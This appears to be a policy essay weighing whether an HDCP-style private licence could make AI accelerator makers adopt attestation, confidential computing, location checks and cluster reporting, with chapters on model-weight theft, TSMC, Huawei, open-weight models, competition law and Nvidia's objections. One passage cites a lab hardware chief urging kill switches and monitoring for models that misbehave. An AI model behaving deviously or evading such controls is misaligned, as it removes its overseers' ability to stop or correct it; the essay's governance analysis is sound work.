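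Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and someone who controls the machine could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in an area of hardware that the machine's administrator cannot read. General-purpose processors have offered this for years. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, in 2023 the H100 became the first GPU to offer it.

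Companies now sell this protection. Dell and SpaceXAI use it to guard proprietary weights on equipment at customers' sites, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. On 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced a version for developers of leading models who want to run them on dedicated servers owned by cloud firms or other businesses (Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026)). Fortanix says model owners have mostly kept their best models off customers' premises because they had no reliable way to protect them. The claim is plausible, though Fortanix profits from it because it sells software for managing the keys.

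A laboratory could refuse unlicensed chips in two ways. Its contract with a cloud firm could require the weights to run only on licensed accelerators, much as Warner Bros. requires HDCP in its contracts with video services. Its key server could also enforce the rule automatically by releasing the key only to licensed chips.

AI customers don't all need model weights the way viewers need films. A hospital or government that wants to run a leading model in its own building needs a chip that the model's owner accepts. But most users send questions to a model over the internet and never hold its weights. A company that trains its own model doesn't need anyone else's weights either, so it could use unlicensed chips for the kind of work that worries regulators most. Models whose weights anyone can download would run on any suitable chip.

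The laboratories' own demand for chips would probably matter more. Film studios buy few televisions, but AI laboratories and their cloud partners are among the largest buyers of accelerators. If a laboratory refused to put its model weights on a maker's chips, the maker would lose sales to both the laboratory and the laboratory's customers.

A laboratory that insisted on chips with built-in confidential computing around the start of 2026 would have suffered too, losing many of its chips and most of its bargaining power with Nvidia. At about that time, elsiejang1 found that only Nvidia's accelerators appeared to have the feature. A Google representative had confirmed that TPUs lacked it. AMD's GPUs could rely on a protected connection to the main processor, a weaker arrangement that may leak information. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and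 Cerebras among the company's suppliers, and argues that different chips suit different work. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

For the same reason, laboratories would find it hard to act together. One that dropped out could use cheaper or more plentiful chips while competitors waited for licensed ones. Some laboratories also belong to companies that make accelerators, or design their own. Google has both a leading model and the TPU, and OpenAI plans to deploy its first accelerator, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. Like Sony with the disc licence, these companies might help write the rules, but each would want terms that suited its own chips.

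### Following the key

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a new model in a cloud firm's data centre abroad, and accepts only chips whose makers have signed a common licence. The process could work like this:

1. An accelerator maker signs the contract. The licensor then signs a certificate for the maker, which lets the maker vouch for its chips.
2. During manufacture, each chip gets its own private key, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
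3. The laboratory encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre.
4. When the server starts, its processor and accelerators record what firmware and software they are running and sign the record.
5. The laboratory's key server compares the record with a list of approved versions. It also checks that the signatures lead back to the licensor and that nobody has revoked the chip.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key into the protected memory, and the model starts.

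A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while the key that decrypts it can be as short as 32 bytes. The laboratory can therefore distribute the encrypted file freely and concentrate on guarding the key. If a chip's maker had not signed the licence, the chip could send an accurate record, but its certificate would lead back only to the maker. The server would not release the key, and the data centre could not use the file.

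Most of this already exists. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes nearly the same sequence, in which a key server releases a model's key only after checking evidence from the hardware. The evidence about the GPU goes to Nvidia's verification service, so Nvidia vouches for its own chips. A common licence would give an outside body authority over the makers, but it would still require trusting them, since a dishonest maker could certify a chip that has a hidden way to read the weights.

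Unlike DCP LLC, the licensor would not need to supply the keys. In Nvidia's current chips, manufacturing equipment fuses a private signing key into the silicon, and the key is never exposed to software (NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*). The licensor would need to protect only its own signing key. But it would lose a useful check on makers that DCP LLC has, since DCP LLC knows how many device keys each one has ordered. The contract could require each maker to register its chips instead.

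Revocation would be much quicker than in HDCP, where a new revocation list may arrive on a disc. A key server could reject a revoked chip the next time it requested a key. But the server containing the chip usually goes through attestation only once, at start-up, so a chip that already had the key could keep working until someone restarted it. HDCP 1.x players check their televisions about every two seconds. A licence for accelerators could require a new check every day, along with proof of the chip's location.

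### What the maker would have to do, and who would pay

The maker's duties would resemble those in the HDCP 2.x robustness rules, but the maker would also have to publish a list of genuine firmware versions and fix security flaws quickly. The eighteen months that HDCP allows would be far too long for a flaw that let an attacker copy a leading model.

RAND's requirements for guarding weights against capable attackers are stricter than HDCP's, at least in elsiejang1's summary. The protected area must resist physical attack, generate the encryption key and keep that key inside. It may run only audited code that returns the model's answers, and may not release the weights or any intermediate results. RAND found in 2024 that GPUs did not meet the requirement to resist physical attack, citing Nvidia's documentation for the H100. The H100 also restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt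 it. A licence that enforced these rules from the start might therefore have excluded every accelerator then on the market.

The maker would pay for the engineering. CNAS estimates the work in months, not dollars, but suppose it cost $100 million. A large maker that earned $20,000 on each of 500,000 chips would spend 1% of its $10 billion profit on a year's chips. A start-up that earned the same on each of 5,000 chips would spend its entire $100 million profit. As with HDCP, the licence would be cheap for large firms but could ruin small ones, unless they could buy a ready-made security module.

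The data centre would run more slowly. Nvidia tested confidential computing on its Blackwell Ultra chips with a model of 397 billion parameters. Output per GPU fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a 5% loss equals the output of 500 chips, which would cost $20 million at an assumed $40,000 each. A cloud firm that already used confidential computing to reassure its customers would lose no further output.

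The laboratory would run the key server and pay part of the other costs through higher prices for chips or cloud services. Film owners had a better deal because television makers and their customers paid for most of HDCP. But a laboratory that spent billions of dollars producing its weights might think a few per cent a reasonable price for protecting them.

### When the weights get out

Rohlf argued that defeating a hardware control should cost an attacker at least as much for the thousandth chip as for the first. Giving each chip its own key helps, but a single firmware flaw could unlock every chip at once. Rohlf's standard is sensible for a rule against smuggling, because a smuggler needs thousands of working chips, but it is too weak for guarding model weights. A thief who opens one licensed chip and copies the weights can run the model on any accelerator, and revoking the chip does not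 recover the weights.

The theft may not require an attack on the chip. Nvidia acknowledges that verified software can still have security flaws, which confidential computing does not fix.

Researchers have tried to make stolen weights less useful. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes soft locks, which make a model run slowly on the wrong hardware, and hard locks, which tie a model cryptographically to a chip using the chip's unique physical characteristics. Other methods build a secret key into the weights, so that the model works badly for anyone without the key. Most of these methods assume that the weights never change, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which proposes a method for models whose owners keep updating them.

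The company Taalas has gone further and built a model permanently into a chip's circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* puts the chip's speed at about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each user, roughly ten times that of a GPU. There is no separate file of weights for a data-centre employee to copy. But the owner cannot easily replace the model with a better one, which is a serious drawback when leading models go out of date in months.

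### Would model owners insist on public rules?

Film owners supported HDCP because it protected their property. Model owners have a similar reason to want attestation, signed firmware and a root of trust, and a public authority could use all three. Model owners have a narrower interest in location. In a document on its work with foreign governments, OpenAI says that it approves access itself and reviews whether a site is suitable for a particular model, so it has reason to check the location of chips that hold its weights. An export-control agency also wants to find smuggled chips that never hold those weights, but such chips don't threaten OpenAI's property.

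Requiring chips to report large clusters would work against the laboratories' interests, because they own or rent most of those clusters. A laboratory would be withholding its weights to make chip makers add a feature that reported on the laboratory itself. Film studios never had to accept anything similar, because HDCP's rules restrict screens and players, not the studios.

Protecting model weights can make public oversight harder. Confidential computing stops a cloud firm from seeing what its customer's program is doing, so the firm would find it harder to recognise and report a large training run. A licence written only for model owners might therefore reduce what a regulator could learn. To prevent this, the licence would have to require the chip to produce a report that the regulator could read.

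Some evidence suggests that laboratories want more than protection from theft. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has called for kill switches in AI clusters and monitoring for abnormal behaviour, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. Ho was worried about models that misbehave, which is a public concern as well as a commercial one. But the laboratory would presumably operate these controls itself, and it might still object to a regulator controlling the kill switches.

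Petrie and colleagues suggest a more plausible way to combine the private and public interests. Demand for secure weights would fund general-purpose attestation hardware, and governments could later require it for particular uses, with the rules set in firmware and law. A laboratory might also accept a public rule in the licence if it expected a stricter law otherwise, or if the rule bound its competitors equally. Without such a reason, model owners would probably insist on security features and some location checks, but not on cluster reporting. A licensor that also wanted cluster reporting would need to withhold something other than weights.

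### Fast links and software

The connections between chips would be a natural place to control the size of a cluster. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that Nvidia designed and, since 2025, has licensed for other companies' chips as NVLink Fusion. Nvidia could require governance features in the licence terms. Its switches could also check a certificate from each chip and block data to any chip that failed, much as an HDCP player withholds protected video from a television that fails its check.

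Rival makers could avoid NVLink. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others support UALink, a shared standard for connecting accelerators, and Google's TPUs already have their own links. A firm can currently build a working UALink chip from the specification without secret keys, so the consortium can withhold only patent licences and membership. Its members could add a handshake with secret keys to a future version and give keys only to firms that accepted common rules. Applying the same rules to NVLink would require an agreement between Nvidia and UALink's members, who set out to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

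CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, would be less useful to a licensor. CUDA's licence already limits reverse engineering that would help programs run on other makers' chips. Rival makers have never had CUDA for their own accelerators and have developed alternatives, so Nvidia can't threaten to take it away. Nvidia could use its software terms to restrict its own customers, but those terms wouldn't bind AMD or Google.

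### Designs and design software

Accelerator makers usually design their own computing circuits but license some smaller parts of the design from other companies, such as general-purpose processors from Arm. Arm could refuse new designs to a firm that had not accepted the rules, but taking back a design it had already delivered would be harder. In 2022 Arm ended the licence of Nuvia, a start-up that Qualcomm had bought, and demanded that Nuvia's designs be destroyed. Qualcomm kept selling chips based on those designs and largely won the resulting court case. A maker could also switch to RISC-V, a processor standard that anyone may use without a licence fee.

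Design software is harder to do without. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, and engineers use programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to arrange and test them. These programs normally need a licence file that expires, so a supplier can refuse to renew it. If it did, finished chips would keep working, but the maker would struggle to design the next generation.

The three suppliers would have to act together, because a maker refused by one could buy from another. They would also give up sales to protect something that belongs to neither them nor their customers. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could break competition law. Film owners faced a similar risk, but they could at least say they were deciding how to license their own films.

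### Factories and memory

A licence could withhold access to advanced chip factories, without which accelerator vendors would have nothing to sell. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on it for accelerators. TSMC could write the licence into its manufacturing contracts and decline orders from firms that had not signed. Unlike a model owner, TSMC would not need encryption to enforce the licence, and its refusal would cover chips for training models as well as running them.

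TSMC would still have to check who its customers are. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC also sees a chip's layout but not necessarily its final firmware, so it could confirm that the chip contains a security module more easily than that the module is used properly. An outside laboratory would probably have to test finished chips.

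The main obstacle is that TSMC has no interest in such a rule. It sells to firms that compete with one another and gains their trust by not competing with them. A private campaign to change their products would risk that trust and could send some orders to Samsung or Intel. TSMC would be much more likely to act if governments required it to, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes, but then the obligation would come from public law.

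Leading accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Each could sell only to accelerator makers that had signed the licence, and ban resale to others, as HDCP's component rules do. When memory is scarce, a supplier loses little by refusing a customer, because another customer will buy the stock, but when it is plentiful, each supplier would be tempted to sell to firms the other two had turned away.

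### The cloud firms' orders

Large cloud firms could make the licence a condition of purchase. A firm would write the required features into its orders, check each chip's attestation, and refuse to connect any chip that failed. This would be simple to enforce, because the firm owns the building and the network. CNAS notes that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

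Buyers have influenced security features before. At an industry workshop in October 2025, elsiejang1 learned that Nvidia began its research on confidential computing for GPUs because one customer asked for it. Google's representative there said that more demand might get the feature onto the plan for TPUs. The job of *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, as advertised by OpenAI, includes aligning partners' hardware with the company's trusted-computing requirements.

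Competitors have also agreed on some of the hardware. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Petrie and colleagues list it among the designs that could be extended into the second processor they propose. A shared design would lower costs for start-ups and make it easier for cloud firms to ask every supplier for the same design.

Common rules on location or cluster size would be harder to agree on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own accelerators, so each would set terms for its competitors' chips and accept terms for its own. They also compete for customers who want computing power quickly. A cloud firm that accepted unlicensed chips could have more computing power to rent out than one that refused them.

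The first four tests from HDCP's history give these results:

| Withheld | By whom | Do buyers or makers need it? | Can the owner refuse it technically? | Would the owners act together? | Is signing cheap compared with the sales at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of leading models | AI laboratories | Partly; training a new model does not require them | Yes, on chips with attestation, but one theft can defeat it | Doubtful | Yes for large makers, perhaps not for start-ups |
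| Fast links | Nvidia, UALink members | Yes for large clusters, but there are several kinds | Yes for NVLink; UALink would need secret keys | Doubtful across the two camps | Probably |
| CUDA | Nvidia | No; rival makers already manage without it | Yes | One owner | No, because rivals have no sales at stake |
| Processor designs | Arm and others | Partly | Only for new designs | Unlikely | Little at stake if a maker can switch |
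| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Yes | Yes, when a licence file expires | Unlikely without a government order | Yes for large makers |
| Advanced manufacturing | Mainly TSMC | Yes | Yes, but front companies can place orders | Nearly one owner, with no reason of its own to refuse | Yes for large makers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes for most leading accelerators | Yes, apart from resale | Doubtful, especially when supply is plentiful | Yes for large makers |
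| Cloud firms' orders | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Yes | Yes | Possible for security features, doubtful for other rules | Yes for large makers |

Two of these could reinforce each other, as the disc licence reinforced HDCP. If a laboratory's hosting contract required licensed chips, a cloud firm could not use unlicensed ones for the laboratory's models. The cloud firm would then have a commercial reason to require the licence in its own chip orders, which would put pressure even on accelerator makers that had never dealt with the laboratory.

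## Which accelerator makers could refuse to sign?

Chinese vendors could refuse most easily, because American export controls already deny them much of what a licensor would threaten to withhold. Google and Amazon could refuse for a long time, since they run most of their accelerators in their own data centres. Start-ups would usually have to sign if a big customer or TSMC insisted. People who already own accelerators would not be parties to the licence.

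The fifth test from HDCP's history is whether good substitutes exist outside the scheme. The disc licence could phase out component video because the companies that made the players had signed it. An accelerator licensor would have no such power over chips from a company that never signed.

### Huawei and other Chinese vendors

Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and sells them mainly in China. In June 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicted that Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon would dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. By the autumn, Eric Xu of Huawei claimed that Ascend already outsold Nvidia there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei admitted that figures for Nvidia's Chinese sales are hard to collect, so the claim depends on Huawei's own data.

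Most of the threats that might work on AMD would fail against Huawei. AMD would be in serious trouble without TSMC's factories or SK Hynix's memory. Huawei has already lost legal access to TSMC's advanced manufacturing and to foreign high-bandwidth memory, so it would lose nothing more by refusing a licence. A licensor might offer to restore that access in return for a signature, but only governments could allow it. Closed American models give Huawei little reason to sign either, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China.

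Huawei's main weakness is supply. At its September conference, the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A shortage of memory is one likely reason. In November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own, but has not named the source. As long as Huawei can't fill its orders at home, it has few chips to spare for foreign buyers who want to avoid a licence.

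That may not last. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) expected the Ascend 960 to go on sale in 2027 and said that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, although its chips still trailed Nvidia's best. A Malaysian data centre operator that found the licence intrusive could then buy Huawei's slower chips instead. It would have to weigh the legal risk, since the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules.

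The Chinese government would probably object too. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied it. A government that suspects a backdoor in Nvidia's chips is unlikely to let an American licensor certify Huawei's, let alone revoke them.

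### A Chinese alternative to HDCP

Chinese television makers have started to build a similar way to avoid HDCP. Their new connector, GPMI, carries video, data and power over one cable. It has its own content protection, ADCP, according to heise's *China develops its own HDMI alternative GPMI*. CNX Software (2025) adds that ADCP uses SM3 and SM4, two Chinese national cryptographic standards. A manufacturer can therefore protect a film sent over GPMI without keys from DCP LLC.

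More than fifty companies, including Huawei, Hisense, Skyworth and TCL, helped to develop the GPMI connector, and Chinese industry standards for it took effect in July 2026. That month Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, said that manufacturers had shipped nearly a million televisions with GPMI chips and that almost all the leading Chinese brands were mass-producing GPMI products (IT之家's *上海海思：采用GPMI芯片的电视出货量已接近百万台* (2026)).

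The million GPMI televisions so far would make up about half of one per cent of one year's worldwide shipments. The research firm TrendForce expected manufacturers to ship 194.65 million televisions in 2026, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球电视出货量同比增长1.3%* (2026). HiSilicon also sells GPMI adapter chips, which suggests that the sets still have to work with older equipment. Most of the sets probably also have HDMI sockets with HDCP, so their makers have not left DCP LLC.

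GPMI could rival HDMI only if companies outside China adopted it widely, according to Fadilpasic's *What Is GPMI, And Is It Actually An Alternative To HDMI?* (2026). Huawei, Skyworth and China's industry ministry are trying to make that easier by supporting a proposal at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards, to write international requirements for ADCP. The proposal was under study in November 2025 (ITU's *Requirements for advanced digital content protection system for digital multimedia interface*). Foreign film owners may be harder to persuade. They would have to approve ADCP as an output for their films, as the disc licence did for HDCP, and there seems to be no public sign that they have.

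GPMI lets its makers avoid depending on an American licensor, but they have kept content protection. Chinese accelerator makers might do the same, putting attestation and signed firmware under a Chinese scheme. Their chips could then protect Chinese model weights as effectively as Nvidia's protect American ones. But foreign regulators would learn nothing from those chips unless the Chinese licensor agreed to share its reports.

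### Google and Amazon

Google owns the TPU, the data centres that hold most TPUs, and a leading model to run on them. If every other laboratory refused to put its weights on TPUs, Google would still have a good use for the chips. Amazon also has a model of its own, Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked as the best American model with downloadable weights.

Google and Amazon also rent their accelerators to other firms, which gives those customers some influence. Anthropic is a customer of both, so it could ask them to sign. But both are also large investors in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, so threatening to leave either one over a licence would be a considerable risk.

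TSMC and the memory makers would have a stronger hold over Google and Amazon, but little reason of their own to use it.

Even if Google signed, the licence might achieve less than it would with Nvidia. Nvidia's chips usually go to another company, which can check whether they do what Nvidia promised. Google makes the TPU, writes its firmware and runs the server, so with a TPU in a Google data centre, Google would be reporting on itself. The licensor would need outside inspectors with access to the design, and Google might refuse them access to protect its trade secrets.

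### Start-ups

Whether a start-up could refuse to sign depends on its customers. Cerebras supplies OpenAI, so it would have to take seriously a demand from OpenAI that its suppliers sign. A start-up whose customers run only open-weight models could ignore the AI laboratories. If memory makers refused to supply companies that hadn't signed, some start-ups would be unaffected, such as Cerebras, which builds its main memory into the processor. TSMC could still stop Cerebras by refusing to make its chips.

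A licensor might exempt small firms, since a security module could cost them a year's profit. Film owners lost little when a maker of industrial monitors stayed out of HDCP, which supports such an exemption. If it covered companies that sell fewer than 5,000 accelerators a year, a buyer who wanted 50,000 unlicensed chips in one year would need at least ten suppliers, and would struggle to train one model across their different designs.

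Exempting small firms becomes a problem when one of them grows. Some buyers would choose its chips because they had no controls, and by the time the firm passed the limit it might have a popular product and no secure hardware. The licensor could deal with this by requiring the basic features in every new design and exempting small firms only from fees and outside testing.

### Chips already sold or smuggled

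Nvidia alone has sold millions of data-centre GPUs without a licence of this kind. Cloud firms generally expect to use a server for five or six years, so many of these chips will still be running in the early 2030s. Owners might keep them longer if new chips came with restrictions.

Software can bring some existing chips under control. In 2025, Nvidia introduced a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which Wccftech reported customers could choose whether to install. Among other things, it shows which country a chip is in. By May 2026, Nvidia was offering it free to all its customers (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026)).

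On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would make the service mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

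This is private regulation, and it seems the closest to HDCP of all the measures so far. Nvidia has something its customers want, and it is attaching a rule about how they must run their equipment. But the rule covers only Nvidia's customers, and a cloud company that dislikes it can buy from AMD. Television makers had no such alternative, because HDCP keys came from only one source.

A smuggler has no reason to install the service. Parameter, a stock-market news site, reported that US prosecutors had uncovered operations that moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips into China. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, and prosecutors presumably don't find every shipment. A laboratory could refuse to send new weights to these chips, but the chips would still run any model their owner already had.

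Location checks also miss chips that stay in a permitted location while someone abroad uses them remotely. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips this way from data centres in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026). To detect this, an inspector would have to look at the data centre's customers.

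### How open-weight models weaken the threat

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the better these models are, the less a chip buyer loses when a laboratory withholds its own weights.

Raschka measured how many days each open-weight model was behind closed models by finding its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then looking up when a publicly available closed model had first done as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

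The gap changes as new models come out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. At its October launch, before the weights were available, Kimi scored above Claude Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

So a buyer that refuses licensed chips has to use a model about three months older, at least by these scores. A viewer whose television lacked HDCP was worse off, because someone who wants to see a particular film will not usually accept a different one. A company that wants software written can use any model that does the job well enough.

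The threat may still have some force. Models can improve a lot in three months. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 ahead of Kimi (337), which was only 14 ahead of Ergo (323), although the two gaps were similar in days. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have better unreleased models. A bank defending itself against hackers might pay a good deal for the newest model, while a company that sorts customer complaints probably wouldn't.

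The supply of open models also depends on Moonshot and its competitors continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, the best free substitute would fall further behind each month. But nobody could withdraw the models already published, and a licensor could hardly plan on the rest of the industry publishing less.

Open-weight models do not help a company get chips, so a licence backed by TSMC or the memory makers would have the same force however good those models became.

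### Legal obstacles

Section 1201, the American ban on circumvention tools, seems to have no equivalent for governance features on chips. If a company sold a program that made an accelerator report a false location, the licensor would have no contract with the seller, and section 1201 itself might not apply. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required exporters to report tampering to the Commerce Department, which is much weaker than a ban on selling the tools for it.

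A new American law would not be enough, because circumvention tools could come from other countries. Film owners could rely on the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which obliges its members, now more than a hundred, to provide legal remedies against circumvention. No treaty requires such remedies for accelerators.

Competition law is a problem for the licence itself. A laboratory can normally decide which chips may hold its weights, but if the leading laboratories agreed to refuse the same chips, a maker that lost sales could accuse them of a boycott. The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* in 1961. A manufacturer of gas heaters complained that gas companies would not supply gas for heaters without an industry association's seal of approval, and alleged that its competitors had influenced the association's tests. The court allowed the case to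 go ahead.

The laboratories might argue that they were only protecting their property. American dress designers made that argument after they jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 1941. Google's participation in an agreement would look especially bad because Google would be helping to exclude chips that compete with its TPU.

A common licence is still possible despite these cases. The licensor could publish objective tests, let an independent body run them, and offer every maker the same terms. It could also ask the US Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge the plan, as companies that pooled their DVD patents did in the 1990s. Or the laboratories could ask Congress to impose the requirement, since American competition law generally leaves companies free to lobby together. That would be safer for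 the laboratories, but the scheme would no longer be private.

Even a lawful licence depends on chips that report honestly, and researchers have already defeated attestation on commercial hardware in laboratory tests.

### How much leakage could each purpose tolerate?

HDCP survived with a broken cipher because film owners could tolerate some copying. How much evasion would be acceptable under an accelerator licence varies greatly with the licence's purpose.

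| Purpose | What one failure can do | How much leakage is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting films | put a free copy online | a lot, if most customers still pay |
| Slowing a rival country through export controls | give the rival some extra chips | some, because the other chips remain out of reach |
| Keeping model weights secret | let a thief run the model anywhere | almost none for that model |
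| Enforcing a limit on large training runs | hide a cluster that breaks the limit | scattered chips, but no large group of them |

If the world had ten million accelerators and 99% of them carried the agreed features, that would be a great success by HDCP's standards. The remaining 1% would be 100,000 chips, about as many as xAI had in the first phase of its Memphis data centre in 2024. These chips would hardly matter to a regulator concerned with leading models if they were spread among thousands of small companies, but if they were all in one building, someone could use them to train a powerful model that nobody outside knew about.

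The share of vendors that sign is therefore a poor measure of whether a licence works. Ten start-ups might refuse without doing any harm, while Huawei alone could supply a whole country. Huawei's refusal could defeat an agreement to limit training runs. It might not matter to an export-control agency that aims to keep American chips away from certain buyers, because those buyers would not get any more Nvidia chips as a result.

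Failures may also be harder to detect with AI accelerators. A studio can find a pirated film on the internet and roughly estimate its lost sales, but an ungoverned cluster may go unnoticed until someone uses the model it trained.

### What governments already require

In December 2026 the US government was closer than any private body to imposing common rules on accelerator makers, but only for some of their chips.

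The Chip Security Act aims to reveal smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must allow checks for illegal diversion.

The bill would not necessarily require a hardware change, because it lets the department choose from several methods. One is a signal that shows where the chip is. Another is a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises, which would need no change to the chip. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, argues that inspections should be random because owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. This is a good objection, although the department could presumably make its visits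 unannounced.

The bill would cover some chips that their makers never sell. American export law generally treats a shipment abroad as an export even when the owner doesn't change, so the bill could cover a TPU that Google sent to its own data centre in Finland. It would not cover a TPU in Ohio or a Huawei chip outside American jurisdiction.

Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense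 Bill*, 2026). Congress had not settled the final text. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect (Newsroom America).

Export licensing already resembles HDCP in that the government withholds a valuable market from companies that reject its terms. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)). *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Nvidia resisted some of the conditions attached to the licences, including a know-your-customer requirement.

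The government could add attestation or location checks to those conditions, and AMD would face the same choice as Nvidia. But access to China is worth less to both companies as Huawei and Cambricon grow, so they would concede less to get it. In November the Commerce Department also announced rules against Chinese companies using American chips remotely. Nvidia said it would apply those rules worldwide and supported efforts to write them into law.

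The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 whose signatories include Nvidia and Google. Reuters reported on 3 December that those two, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments concern how companies manage themselves, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei are not among the six. The Accord still shows that a chip maker and several of its largest customers can accept common terms when a government brings them together.

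### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia argued against built-in controls in August 2025, when some American lawmakers wanted tracking technology in its chips and Chinese officials alleged that the chips already had backdoors (Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*). The company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

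Its main argument is that a control that can disable chips remotely creates a single point of failure, which hackers or a hostile state might learn to exploit. Nvidia's GPUs run in hospitals and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres, so the damage could spread well beyond the companies a regulator wanted to restrain.

Nvidia's criticism is a strong argument against a remote kill switch. It is much weaker against attestation and location checks, which need not give anyone the power to stop a chip. Some of the danger already exists, because anyone who stole the key Nvidia uses to sign its firmware might be able to send harmful updates to a great many GPUs. Of the proposals, the criticism applies most strongly to an operating licence that expires, because a failure at the licensor could shut down chips all over the world.

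Nvidia compares such controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government kept a way to obtain each chip's key, and the project failed. The comparison is inexact because attestation does not require anyone to hold a copy of the customer's encryption keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while evading the government's access. This flaw, Clipper's best known, is an awkward example for Nvidia because it did not let outsiders take over the chip. It was a failure of enforcement, though, and should worry anyone who designs an accelerator licence.

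Nvidia also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that customers knowingly agree to run. It has weakened that distinction by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies. The service is still software, and customers know about it, but those companies can no longer decline it and keep renting out Nvidia's GPUs on the approved terms. The timing suggests political pressure, since Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Jensen Huang, its newly reinstated chief executive (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), was due to appear before Congress.

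The hardest objection to answer concerns trust. Nvidia argues that built-in controls would make foreign customers doubt American technology, and the Chinese inquiry into the H20 shows that an allegation alone can cause trouble. If every American maker signed the licence, Nvidia would not lose those customers to AMD, but they could still go to Huawei. A government that feared Washington might one day switch off its data centres could decide to accept a slower chip.
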